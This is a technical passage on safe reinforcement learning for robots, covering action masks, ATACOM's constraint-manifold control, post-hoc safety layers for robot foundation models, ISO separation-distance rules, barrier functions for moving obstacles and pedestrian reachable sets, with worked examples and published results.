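The distributional mask is closest to discrete masking, since it truncates the policy's probability distribution to the safe set. Sampling from the truncated distribution requires a random walk inside the set, with $N^3$ steps for an $N$-dimensional action.

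Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with an unmasked policy and with a policy whose forbidden actions they replaced with random permitted ones. When the robot had to steer around an obstacle to a goal, the average return was 19 with the generator mask, -14 with the distributional mask, -20 with the ray mask, -60 with replacement and -71 without any restriction. On two drone tasks, masks and replacement did about equally well. They suggest that masking has an advantage when the safe set is not too small. The safe set covered 70% of the action space in the obstacle task and 25 to 28% in the drone tasks. The fourth task fits this explanation less well, because a simulated walker had to stay within a power limit that over 92% of possible actions exceed, yet it earned 1,942 points with the ray mask and 235 with replacement.

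Training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower on the walker task, so Stolz and colleagues left it out of that experiment. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) adapted the ray mask to algorithms that directly compute how each action affects the reward in a simulator. On three control tasks, their safeguarded policies performed as well as or better than policies trained without a safeguard.

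None of these masks covers safe actions that fall into separate groups, such as steering left or right of a pillar but not straight at it. *FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) handles less regular sets with a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a reversible map from a simple distribution to the permitted actions. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also makes a flow the last step of the policy. FlowPG needs many examples of permitted actions to train its flow. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) avoids this need by constructing the map from the constraints themselves.

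A learned map offers weaker protection than a ray mask, because a badly trained network can output a forbidden action. A continuous map also can't split one connected region into separate pieces, so if the safe actions form separate groups, a flow that reaches more than one group must also output some unsafe actions between them.

### Moving along the constraint surface

ATACOM (short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") doesn't compute the safe action set at all. It uses the constraint's slope to find directions in which the robot can move without breaking it. In the version by Liu and colleagues, the method works as follows:

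1. Write the constraint as $k(s)\le 0$. For the idealised cart, $k=0.5-d$.
2. Add a slack variable $\mu\ge0$ that turns the inequality into an equation, $c=k(s)+\mu=0$. For the cart, $\mu=d-0.5$, the distance it has to spare. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. For the cart this is just a line.
3. Let the slack change at the rate $\dot\mu=\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$, where $u_\mu$ is an artificial input and $\alpha$ shrinks to zero as $\mu$ does.
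4. Find the combinations of real action and artificial input that leave $c$ unchanged. For the cart, they satisfy $v+\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu=0$. These are the directions tangent to the surface.
5. Let the policy decide how far to move in each of these directions.

This slack variable measures how far the robot is from breaking a constraint, whereas the one in a quadratic program measures how far the robot may break one.

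With tangent directions of length one, the cart's speed for a policy output $u$ is

$$v=\frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}}\;u$$

If $\alpha(\mu)=10\mu$, with $\mu$ in metres, an output of 0.8 gives 0.78 m/s at a gap of 1.0 m, 0.36 m/s at 0.55 m and 0.08 m/s at 0.51 m. Near the obstacle, this limits the cart's speed in proportion to its remaining margin, as a barrier function does. The table compares the methods at a gap of 0.55 m, with all speeds in m/s.

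| Policy output | Projection onto the safe range | Linear map | Ray mask | ATACOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0 | -0.25 | -0.10 | 0 |
| -1.0 | -1.00 | -1.00 | -1.00 | -0.45 |

ATACOM slows the cart's retreat as much as its approach. If the cart could also move sideways along a long wall, its sideways speed would not change. A steeper function $\alpha$ distorts the action less. In simulated tests by Liu and colleagues, a robot whose slack function was too gentle moved too cautiously to reach its target in time.

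The directions must also vary smoothly from one state to the next. Standard matrix routines can suddenly flip a direction, so an output that moved the robot left now moves it right. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, found a similar ambiguity in the original ATACOM, which used $\mu^2$ in place of $\mu$. The same gap corresponded to two slack values with opposite directions, and training could fail because the policy can't observe the slack. Later versions use a one-to-one slack variable and keep the directions aligned with the robot's original axes.

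### Drift and error correction

The complete controller adds two terms to the policy's choice:

$$\begin{bmatrix}a\\u_\mu\end{bmatrix}=B\,u-J^{\dagger}\psi-\lambda J^{\dagger}c$$

The columns of $B$ are the tangent directions. The matrix $J$ describes how the action and the artificial input change $c$. Its pseudo-inverse, $J^{\dagger}$, gives the smallest input that produces a desired change in $c$.

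The drift $\psi$ is the rate at which the constraint value would change if the robot's action and the artificial input were both zero. If the obstacle approaches the cart at speed $w$, then $\psi=w$ and the drift term adds $-w/(1+\alpha^2)$ to the cart's velocity. For an obstacle approaching at 0.2 m/s, this term contributes a retreat speed of 0.2 m/s when the gap is 0.5 m, 0.16 m/s at 0.55 m and less than 0.01 m/s at 1.0 m. Liu and colleagues set negative drift to zero, because the robot would otherwise follow obstacles that move away.

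This term needs the obstacle's velocity. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters using a simple controller that steered a simulated robot towards a target among ten obstacles, which circled at up to half the robot's speed. The robot succeeded in every run when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities, in 93% of runs when it estimated them from noisy positions, and in 55% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. When the obstacles moved at up to the robot's own speed, it succeeded in 90% of runs with exact velocities. Sometimes several obstacles closed in at once, and no action satisfied every constraint.

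The last term of the controller corrects errors. Inside the safe set, one can always choose $\mu$ so that $c=0$, and the term vanishes. But if the cart is at 0.48 m, the slack can't go below zero, so $c$ is about 0.02 m. With $\lambda=10$ per second, the correction moves the cart back at 0.2 m/s.

Such errors occur because a tangent is only a local approximation, and the robot follows it for a whole control step. With the steeper function $\alpha(\mu)=50\mu$, an output of 0.8 at a gap of 0.55 m gives 0.74 m/s. In 0.1 s the cart covers 7.4 cm and the gap shrinks to 0.476 m, although the method is safe in continuous time. With steps of 0.01 s, the cart moves less than 1 cm before the controller recalculates. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call the error correction necessary when time is discrete, so the preventive method includes a component that acts only after a violation.

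Liu and colleagues prove that a robot starting close enough to the constraint surface converges to it, and that one starting on the surface stays there. The proof holds even when the policy's output changes randomly. The error also stays bounded under a bounded disturbance. If the cart drifts 0.05 m/s faster than commanded, setting $\lambda=10$ keeps it within 5 mm of the limit.

The proof assumes that the constraints are differentiable and that an action within the robot's physical limits can satisfy them. The number of constraints at their limit also can't exceed the number of control inputs. For a robot that controls acceleration, the designer must first replace the position constraint with one that involves speed. Like a badly chosen barrier function, the new constraint may require more braking than the robot can deliver. Liu and colleagues describe designing constraints that respect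 these limits as an open problem.

### Learning air hockey on a real robot

Liu and colleagues tested whether a robot could safely learn on its own hardware by using ATACOM on a seven-joint arm that had to hit an air hockey puck into the opposite goal. The 21 constraints limited the joint angles, kept the mallet at the right height and within the table's edges, and kept the rest of the arm from hitting the table. The policy chose joint speeds 50 times a second.

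After training in simulation, the policy scored in 87% of attempts there but in only 12% on the real table, because the arm and the puck moved slightly differently. The robot then practised on the table for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each shot. After 500 episodes the policy was worse than at the start, because its estimates of future reward still reflected the simulator. By the end, it scored in 71% of attempts, compared with 30% for a conventional planner, although the planner hit the puck harder. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations was close to zero.

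The real-robot study didn't compare ATACOM with another safety method, so it shows that safe practice was possible with ATACOM, not that a projection filter would have done worse. In simulation, even with an accurate model of the robot's speed limits, 0.1% of episodes contained a violation. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the low control rate and to tracking errors. Violations generally increased when the model overstated how fast the joints could move, because the controller then commanded speeds that the arm couldn't reach.

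### The price of prevention

A mask requires identifying most of the safe actions in each state, whereas a replacement filter needs only one. Krasowski and colleagues point out that if verification can confirm only a few actions as safe, the policy can't explore enough to find the best one. ATACOM avoids computing the set of safe actions, but it needs constraints with known gradients and a model of how the robot responds to its actions.

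In return, ATACOM replaces the solver of a projection filter with an explicit formula. This saves little training time, about 7 minutes out of 5 hours in one of Liu and colleagues' experiments. The formula also always returns an action, even when constraints conflict and a quadratic program without slack would return none. In that case, the action is only the best compromise and may be unsafe.

Prevention is also as vulnerable as a filter to errors in the obstacle's measured position. Since ATACOM uses only the current state and its rate of change, the robot can become trapped between several obstacles without having violated a constraint.

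### Adding a preventive layer after training

Such a layer can prevent unsafe actions or correct them, depending on whether the policy was trained with it. A policy trained with ATACOM outputs a choice among tangent directions, so it never proposes an unsafe action. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner et al., 2025) instead adds the layer to two general-purpose robot policies trained without it, Octo and the vision-language-action model π0. These policies output ordinary robot speeds, some of them unsafe. The layer substitutes each output for $u$ in the controller equation, and the robot executes the result.

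The mathematics is the same as before, but the layer now works as a post-hoc correction. Unlike projection, it also alters safe proposals near an obstacle. The models can still work with these changes because the directions in $B$ stay close to the robot's original axes, so "move left" still means roughly the same thing. The layer also runs faster than the model, at 60 updates a second compared with 15 for π0.

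In three tasks on a real arm, π0 had to pick up an object and put it in a box, with up to three obstacles on the table. Without the layer, the model often hit the table or knocked obstacles over. With the layer, every trajectory was safe. The average success rate was similar, and it rose on the easiest task, apparently because the gripper no longer struck the table before grasping. The average time per task increased from 23 to 25 s. In simulated air hockey, Octo broke the constraints even though it had learned from safe demonstrations. Adding the layer eliminated these violations.

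The layer enforces only the constraints it receives. Tölle and colleagues computed boxes around the obstacles from several depth cameras. To make the boxes reliable, they marked the objects in the images by hand, so an object they didn't mark would have no constraint.

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a ray mask. At each step, the method samples 1,024 nearby arm positions, uses a simulator to find those that collide, and cuts them away with flat planes. It repeats this until a statistical test indicates, with 99.5% confidence, that at most 2% of the remaining region is unsafe. The mask then shrinks the proposed movement towards the arm's current position instead of the centre of the safe set. If the policy proposes standing still, the arm therefore stays still, which solves the problem of the cart that rolls backwards. If the test doesn't pass within 12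 rounds, a fallback moves the arm towards the middle of the region.

Beaudin and colleagues compared X-Safe with RAIL, a filter based on reachable sets, on a simulated arm that picked a can out of a cluttered bin.

| Safeguard | Task success | Share of steps in collision | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% | – |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 22.5% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 54.2% |

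X-Safe intervened more than twice as often as RAIL but reduced performance less, so frequent intervention doesn't necessarily hinder the agent. Many of X-Safe's interventions only slowed a safe movement. The fallback was used in only 4% of steps, but when Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with a simple stop, success fell to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

The guarantee limits the unsafe share of the region, not the probability of a collision. The two are equal only if the policy picks actions uniformly from the region, and a policy that repeatedly picks actions from the same unsafe corner would collide more often than that share suggests. Beaudin and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and the collision rate in their tests was far below 2%.

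On a real arm with a cylinder in its usual path, the unprotected policy hit something in all 25 runs, while X-Safe hit nothing. With X-Safe, success fell from 52% to 44%, and successful runs took 97 s instead of 54 s. In the remaining failures, the fallback repeatedly pushed the arm away from the cylinder and the policy pushed it back. X-Safe can add an obstacle that appears during a task, but it treats every obstacle as stationary when it checks the next movement, so it doesn't yet cover people moving around the arm.

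## How the required distance grows when an obstacle moves

A safeguard that treats every obstacle as stationary, as X-Safe does, leaves too little room when a person walks towards the robot, because the person keeps moving while the robot reacts and brakes. If the robot knows the person's velocity and that velocity stays constant, a short calculation gives the required distance. The robot needs further margins if the person may change speed or direction.

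### Stopping before contact

At 1 m/s, the braking cart needs 0.35 m to stop in front of a wall. It also needs time, 0.1 s to react and 0.5 s to brake at 2 m/s². A person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in those 0.6 s. The cart therefore has to start reacting when the person is still 0.96 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 1.31 m away. For an obstacle approaching at speed $w$, the required distance is

$$S=w\left(\tau+\frac{v}{b}\right)+v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

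The first term is the obstacle's travel while the cart reacts and brakes, and the other two are the cart's own travel.

| Cart speed | Distance needed for a wall | Distance needed for a person at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.11 m | 0.67 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.35 m | 1.31 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.20 m | 2.96 m |

When the cart moves at 1 m/s, the person's movement accounts for almost three quarters of the required distance, so the cart's stopping time matters more than its stopping distance. Brakes twice as strong would shorten the required distance by 12.5 cm for a wall and by about 53 cm for the person.

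The formula also gives a speed limit for a given gap. With a 1 m gap, the cart may drive at up to 1.81 m/s towards a wall, but only 0.77 m/s towards the person.

At a distance of 1.31 m, the cart stops just as the person reaches it, which meets Thumm and Althoff's requirement of stopping before contact. Leaving half a metre between them when the cart stops would require 1.81 m, and a person who kept walking would cover that half metre in another 0.31 s.

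Avoiding contact altogether is harder, because the cart has to reverse until it moves as fast as the person. If it can do so at the same 2 m/s², it has to remove a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, which takes

$$(v+w)\tau+\frac{(v+w)^2}{2b}=0.26+1.69=1.95\text{ m}.$$

It must then go on reversing for as long as the person keeps coming.

### The rule for industrial robots

Industrial safety rules use much the same sum. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification better known as ISO/TS 15066, applies to industrial robots that work alongside people. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization.) One of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, lets the robot move only while the person is farther away than

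$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r.$$

The first three terms are the person's travel, the robot's travel during its reaction time and its travel while braking. For the cart these are 0.96, 0.10 and 0.25 m. The term $C$ allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Adding 10 cm for reach, 5 cm for error in the person's position and 2 cm for error in the cart's raises the total from 1.31 to 1.48 m. The same rule prescribes the figure of 1.6 m/s for systems that do not measure the person's speed.

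IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, reports that ISO has incorporated the content of the 2016 specification into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. The British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), has a clause on speed and separation monitoring and requires European standards bodies to withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027. But ISO still lists the 2016 specification as current and last confirmed it in 2022.

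Neither document covers every robot that might come near a person. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes service robots in places open to the public and the hazards of mounting a robot arm on a mobile platform. A delivery cart in a hospital corridor would need other rules, although the required distance would be calculated the same way.

### Adding the obstacle's velocity to the barrier condition

An approaching obstacle uses up some of the margin $h$ that a barrier function protects. For the idealised cart, $h=d-0.5$ now shrinks at the rate $v+w$. The condition $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$ becomes

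$$v\ \le\ \alpha h-w.$$

With $h=0.5$ m and $\alpha=1$ per second, an obstacle approaching at 0.6 m/s lowers the cart's speed limit from 0.5 to −0.1 m/s. The cart therefore has to back away, even though it is still half a metre beyond the minimum distance.

For a general robot, the barrier function depends on time as well as on the robot's state, and the condition gains one term:

$$\nabla h\cdot f(s)+\nabla h\cdot g(s)\,a+\frac{\partial h}{\partial t}\ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

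The new term is the rate at which the obstacle's motion alone changes $h$. It does not depend on the robot's action, so the filter still solves a quadratic program with linear constraints. ATACOM's drift term serves the same purpose.

Suppose a filter leaves the term out, and the policy keeps proposing full speed ahead. The cart drives at $\alpha h$, the limit for a stationary obstacle, and the margin follows

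$$h(t)=(0.5+0.6)\,e^{-t}-0.6.$$

It reaches zero after about 0.61 s. The filter then starts to back the cart away, but too slowly, and the obstacle hits it after about 2.4 s. The quadratic program has a solution throughout, and the cart follows it.

A designer could compensate with a larger fixed buffer. Adding $w/\alpha$, here 0.6 m, to the minimum distance produces the same speed limit as the velocity term, but the cart would then keep 1.1 m away from stationary obstacles too. Liu and colleagues encountered this trade-off in 2022, when they simulated a mobile robot that had to avoid a second robot crossing the same room. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer performed much worse there than around a stationary table or shelf. It corrected an action only when a constraint was about to fail, so it needed a larger threshold to cope with the moving robot, which interfered with the task.

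When the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the cart cannot keep its clearance even with the velocity term. The condition requires it to retreat at 1.1 m/s or faster, but its maximum is 1 m/s, so no permitted command satisfies the condition. A different $\alpha$ would only change when this happens. The person gains 0.6 m on the cart every second, so the half-metre margin lasts 0.83 s at full retreat. In the sense discussed earlier, $d-0.5$ is not a valid barrier function for an obstacle that can outrun the robot indefinitely. The designer must either settle for stopping before contact or give the robot room to step aside.

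The velocity term is also only as accurate as the velocity measurement. If the sensors report positions but not velocities, the filter can estimate velocity by dividing the change in position between two readings by the time between them, as Derajić does. With 20 readings a second, position errors of 1 cm in opposite directions put both the velocity estimate and the cart's speed limit off by 0.4 m/s.

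### When the obstacle moves away

A receding obstacle has a negative $w$, so the idealised cart needs a smaller margin. If the obstacle moves away at 0.3 m/s, the cart may approach at 0.8 m/s when $h=0.5$ m, and may follow at 0.3 m/s when it is at the minimum distance.

The formula for $S$ can underestimate the required distance when the obstacle is moving away. Suppose the cart drives at 1 m/s behind a person walking away at 0.5 m/s. Setting $w=-0.5$ gives a required distance of only 5 cm, which is how much the gap shrinks by the time the cart stops. But the gap is smallest earlier, when the cart has slowed to the person's speed. By then the cart has gained 5 cm on the person during its reaction time and 6.25 cm while braking, so the required distance is 11.25 cm.

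This figure assumes that the person keeps walking. If the person stops suddenly, the cart needs 0.35 m, the same distance as for a wall. A cautious filter therefore doesn't shorten the required distance when an obstacle is moving away, and neither does the later version of ATACOM.

### Distance, direction or both

In two dimensions, an obstacle can come close to a robot without being on a collision course, and the robot can avoid it by steering. Whether they collide depends on the relative velocity $v_{\text{rel}}$, the obstacle's velocity minus the robot's. *Beyond Collision Cones* (Park, Kim and Panagou, 2025) compares several barrier functions for this situation. Let $p$ be the vector from the robot's centre to the obstacle's and $r$ the sum of their radii.

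The distance barrier is

$$h_{\text{dist}}=\|p\|^2-r^2.$$

The barrier $h$ has no velocity term, so velocity affects the filter only through the rate of change of $h$. This rate depends on the closing speed, which is the part of the relative velocity along the line between the two centres. The filter may therefore brake for an obstacle that would have passed safely to one side.

The collision-cone barrier uses the direction of the relative velocity instead. From the robot's centre, draw the two tangents to a circle of radius $r$ around the obstacle. If neither body changes its velocity, they will collide exactly when the robot's motion relative to the obstacle points between the tangents. The barrier is

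$$h_{\text{cone}}=p\cdot v_{\text{rel}}+\|v_{\text{rel}}\|\sqrt{\|p\|^2-r^2}$$

and it is negative inside this cone. Speed scales the value up or down but never changes its sign. The barrier thus treats a head-on approach at 1 cm/s from 100 m away as unsafe. On a line, where every approach is head-on, the cart could never move towards an obstacle.

When there are many obstacles, the cones can cover every direction. Suppose $r$ is 1 m and seven stationary obstacles are evenly spaced in a ring 2 m from the robot. Each cone is then 60° wide, so together they forbid every movement, even though the robot has a metre of free space around it.

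Park and colleagues' own proposal, the dynamic parabolic barrier, also takes the distance and the speed into account:

$$h_{\text{par}}=v_{\parallel}+k_\lambda\,\frac{D}{\|v_{\text{rel}}\|}\,v_{\perp}^2+k_\mu D,\qquad D=\sqrt{\|p\|^2-r^2}$$

Here $v_{\parallel}$ is the relative velocity along the line from robot to obstacle, negative when they approach each other, and $v_{\perp}$ is the sideways component. The last term allows a head-on approach at up to $k_\mu D$, much as the cart's barrier allows a speed proportional to its margin. The middle term allows a faster approach when there is sideways motion, and this extra allowance grows with distance.

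Suppose the centres are 1.3 m apart and $r$ is 0.5 m, so $D$ is 1.2 m. With $\alpha=1$ for the distance barrier and both parabola constants set to 0.5, the barriers give the following results for four relative motions.

| Relative motion | Outcome at constant velocity | Distance | Cone | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on at 0.5 m/s | Collision | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Head-on at 1 m/s | Collision | Refused | Refused | Refused |
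| 1 m/s, 30° off centre | Passes with 15 cm to spare | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| 1 m/s, 37° off centre | Passes with 28 cm to spare | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

Allowing the slow head-on approach is reasonable because the robot can still slow down or turn later. The third row shows that the parabola is sometimes stricter than the cone. With these constants, it rules out a close pass that the cone allows, and at higher speeds it also rules out wider passes.

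Park and colleagues prove that the parabolic barrier is valid for a car-like robot with limited acceleration and steering, provided the constants satisfy two inequalities. The proof assumes that the robot keeps moving forwards and that there is only one obstacle, which moves at constant velocity. Their simulations used up to 100 obstacles. With ten obstacles, the parabolic filter brought the robot to its goal in every trial. As the number of obstacles grew, the other filters' quadratic programs more often had no solution. One of those filters combined a hard distance barrier with a cone that it could relax for a penalty. This reduced unnecessary corrections, but the filter had more collisions and more unsolvable programs than the parabolic one.

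### Blindness to steering

The distance barrier has another weakness on robots that control acceleration and turning rate. The filter has to apply the barrier condition twice, as with the braking cart, before either control appears in it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DODGER*, show that the turning rate then enters with a coefficient of size

$$2\,\|p\|\,\|v_{\text{robot}}\|\sin\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the robot's direction of travel and the line to the obstacle. For a robot moving at 1 m/s towards an obstacle 2 m away, the coefficient is 4 at a right angle, 0.35 at 5° and zero when the obstacle is straight ahead. In that last position, turning has no immediate effect on the constraint, so the filter can satisfy it only by changing speed, even if a slight turn would avoid the obstacle. (Policies trained with this barrier turned too much.)

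The obstacle's velocity does not appear in the coefficient, so if a pedestrian crosses directly in front of the robot from right to left, the distance barrier does not steer the robot behind the pedestrian. The parabolic barrier does favor passing behind, because a right turn increases the sideways relative velocity and so raises $h$. If the obstacle is stationary and directly ahead, however, left and right turns are equivalent, and a small turn has no immediate effect on the parabola either. The validity proof in *Beyond Collision Cones* relies on acceleration and braking where steering may have no effect.

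### The time needed to change velocity

A cone shows which velocities are safe, but a robot's momentum prevents it from changing velocity instantly, so it may collide before it reaches the velocity it chose outside the cone. If the robot can accelerate at 2 m/s², a sideways change of 1 m/s takes half a second, during which a person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles*, therefore work with accelerations. If $p_0$ and $v_0$ are the robot's present position and velocity relative to the obstacle, and the relative acceleration $a$ stays constant, the relative position after $t$ seconds is

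$$p(t)=p_0+v_0t+\tfrac12at^2.$$

An acceleration is forbidden if this distance ever falls to $r$ or less. The cart and the person are 1.31 m apart and closing at 2.6 m/s, so avoiding contact altogether takes a relative acceleration of more than 2.58 m/s², even if the cart reacts instantly and both are treated as points. The cart can manage only 2 m/s², so it can stop before the person arrives but can't move away fast enough to avoid contact.

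In a plane, the set of forbidden accelerations has a curved boundary. Earlier attempts to calculate that boundary included accelerations that would make the robot touch the obstacle's edge at one moment but pass through the obstacle at another. Gao and colleagues check the entire path to exclude these cases. They then draw a straight line with all the forbidden accelerations on one side and allow only accelerations on the other side. This rules out some harmless accelerations but gives a quadratic program one linear constraint per obstacle. In simulation, the method scaled to 1,000 robots exchanging places across a circle. The calculation assumes that both robot and obstacle hold their accelerations constant within each control cycle, and the guarantee requires the constraints to hold throughout the cycle.

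### Learning the safe set in relative coordinates

The barriers above are hand-designed formulas, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set. Derajić avoids a new calculation for every scene with a moving obstacle by describing each encounter relative to the robot, so the collision region is always the same disc around the robot.

For a wheeled robot among pedestrians, the method works as follows:

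1. Describe the encounter with four numbers: the pedestrian's position relative to the robot (two numbers), relative heading and walking speed.
2. Compute the reachability value for every combination on a grid of 1.28 million points. The robot steers to avoid the pedestrian, while the pedestrian may turn at up to 0.35 rad/s in the least favourable direction. This takes about 10 s on a graphics card.
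3. Train a small neural network to reproduce the result, which takes about five and a half minutes.
4. While the robot drives, evaluate the same network for every pedestrian in range and combine the values into one barrier function for the filter.

The network learns only a correction to the distance. The barrier for one pedestrian is

$$h=(\|p\|-0.8)-\rho,\qquad \rho\ge0$$

where 0.8 m is the distance at which the two footprints, including a buffer, meet, and $\rho$ is the network's output. Because $\rho$ cannot be negative, no training error can make the filter classify an overlap as safe. An error can still make $\rho$ too small, in which case the filter reacts too late. The correction can be large. The robot in these tests could not drive slower than 0.25 m/s, and with a pedestrian coming straight at it at 1.2 m/s, the unsafe region extended several metres ahead.

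The value already accounts for the pedestrian's worst-case turn, so the filter uses the pedestrian's measured velocity in the time-varying barrier condition. Assuming the worst-case turn again in this condition would restrict the robot unnecessarily.

To combine $m$ pedestrians, Derajić uses a smooth version of the minimum:

$$h_{\text{all}}=-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{-\beta h_i}$$

An ordinary minimum would make the filter switch abruptly when a different pedestrian became the most dangerous. The smooth minimum is never higher than the true minimum, so it is conservative. With $\beta=4$, the value used for the wheeled robot, two pedestrians with individual values of 0.1 and 0.2 give a combined value of about −0.03. This puts the robot outside the combined safe set, although neither pedestrian alone would. A new pedestrian coming into range can also suddenly put the robot outside the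 set.

Derajić tested the filter in simulated crowds that did not try to avoid the robot, with 100 scenarios for each crowd size. The wheeled robot crossed without a collision in about 95% of scenarios with 5 pedestrians, 92% with 10 and 82% with 15. The best of four planners that predict motion over the next 2 s avoided collisions in 64% of scenarios with 15 pedestrians. One of those planners used a network trained on 40,000 whole scenes that took about 35 hours to prepare.

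A second experiment used a simulated quadcopter and compared filters around the same simple controller, which steered straight for the goal.

| Barrier | Success with 5 pedestrians | Success with 20 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, reachability-based | 100% | about 91% |
| Distance, condition applied twice | 95% | 79% |
| Collision cone | 98% | 76% |

Path lengths and travel times were similar, so the learned filter did not gain its advantage by taking long detours. Its barrier accounts for the quadcopter's acceleration limits, whereas with the distance barrier only the designer's two constants determine how early braking begins. Derajić tuned all three filters with the same search but cautions that the experiment does not separate the barrier's effect from that of the constants chosen. In the single scenario tested with real miniature quadcopters, which had five flying obstacles, only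 the learned filter avoided a collision.

The method considers each pedestrian separately, so it can overestimate safety. A robot may be able to avoid one person by turning left and another by turning right, but not both at once. Smoothing doesn't correct for this. The robot also detected pedestrians only within 3.3 m. If it drove at 1 m/s towards a pedestrian approaching at 1.2 m/s, the gap would shrink from 3.3 m to the 0.8 m limit in about 1.1 s. Some of the recorded failures involved pedestrians who turned more sharply than the assumed 0.35 rad/s.

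## Safety margins when the obstacle's future motion is unknown

A person may stop, turn or speed up at any moment, so a margin based on their present velocity can be too small. The designer can instead leave room for every motion a person is capable of, or measure how wrong the robot's past predictions were and leave room for errors of that size.

### Every place the person could reach

Suppose nobody near the robot moves faster than 1.6 m/s. After $t$ seconds, a person is somewhere within a circle of radius $1.6\,t$ metres around their current position. This circle is the person's reachable set. Its radius grows to 0.96 m in the 0.6 s that the braking cart needs to stop from 1 m/s, and to 3.2 m over a 2 s plan. Errors in the measured position add to the radius, and delays add to $t$.

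An acceleration limit shrinks the set of positions the person could reach, but mainly over short periods. If the person is walking at 1.2 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in any direction, after 0.6 s they are within 0.36 m of where a steady walk would have taken them. Adding this limit to the speed limit reduces the area they could be in from 2.9 m² to less than 0.4 m². After 2 s they could be up to 4 m from the steady-walk position, and the limit reduces the area only from 32 m² to 23 m².

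For someone walking straight at the cart at 1.6 m/s, the worst-case distance is 1.31 m, the same as when the person's velocity is known. But when only a limit on the person's speed is known, the cart needs the same distance from someone who is standing still or walking away.

### The freezing robot problem

With one person per 10 m² of floor, the circles for a 2 s plan have a combined area more than three times the floor area. Unless people are bunched together, hardly any place is certain to be free at the end of the plan. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion, in which cautious predictions for several people together block every path. *Frozone* (2020) defines the resulting freezing robot problem as one where the collision-avoidance module finds that every possible velocity may lead to a collision. The robot then stops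 or moves back and forth indefinitely.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost* repeats an argument from earlier work that a robot could freeze in a dense crowd even if it could predict everyone's path exactly. People usually get through because others make room, so the robot needs a model of that cooperation. But a robot that relies on people stepping aside gives up the worst-case guarantee, since one person who doesn't notice it is enough to cause a collision. *Frozone* predicts where pedestrians might trap the robot and steers around that zone early, without assuming cooperation, in crowds of up to about one person per square metre.

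Another option is to shorten the time each safety check must cover. The table shows the effect for the braking cart at 1 m/s.

| What one check covers | Time | Radius of the person's reachable set | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2 s plan | 2.0 s | 3.20 m | 32 m² |
| A 1 s action, then a stop | 1.6 s | 2.56 m | 21 m² |
| One 0.1 s step, then a stop | 0.7 s | 1.12 m | 3.9 m² |
| A stop alone | 0.6 s | 0.96 m | 2.9 m² |
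| A stop with brakes twice as strong | 0.35 s | 0.56 m | 1.0 m² |

Re-checking every 0.1 s instead of once per action cuts the area the obstacle could reach by about four fifths. Stronger brakes reduce this area by a larger proportion than they reduce the time to stop, because the area grows with the square of the time.

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the shield for robot arms, which already works this way, to mobile robots. A short check can let the robot begin an action that ends in an emergency stop. To avoid this, they also check the whole action plus a stop before the robot begins. If this longer check fails, they look for a replacement, either by random sampling or by shortening the movement. The shield still enforces safety, so an error in the longer check does not cause a collision. On a simulated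 arm working near a person, the shield alone intervened in 2.5% of the policy's steps, and adding either replacement method reduced this to about 0.25%. Random sampling worked less well in navigation tasks, where it often failed to find an acceptable action.

### Stopped at contact

As it did for the arm, the shield only requires the robot to have stopped before anyone could touch it. Short checks would be of little use if the robot had to avoid contact forever, because a person's reachable set keeps growing and eventually covers any place the robot could stop.

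Thumm and colleagues call such an end state invariably safe, and count any fully stopped arm or mobile robot as being in one. In navigation tasks from Safety Gym, their shielded robots did not collide with fixed or moving obstacles. But some of those tasks also penalised the robot for touching the wrong button, and the correct button changed as soon as the robot touched it. A robot resting on a button could therefore go from safe to unsafe without moving, so Thumm and colleagues had to leave the buttons out of the shield, and the shielded robots were penalised for touching them.

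### People the robot cannot see

A reachable set is normally computed from an obstacle's measured position, but a person hidden behind a parked van has no measured position. In Safety Gym, one obstacle can block the robot's distance sensor from detecting another. Thumm and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the shield every obstacle's exact position, because accounting for hidden obstacles would have made the shield more restrictive.

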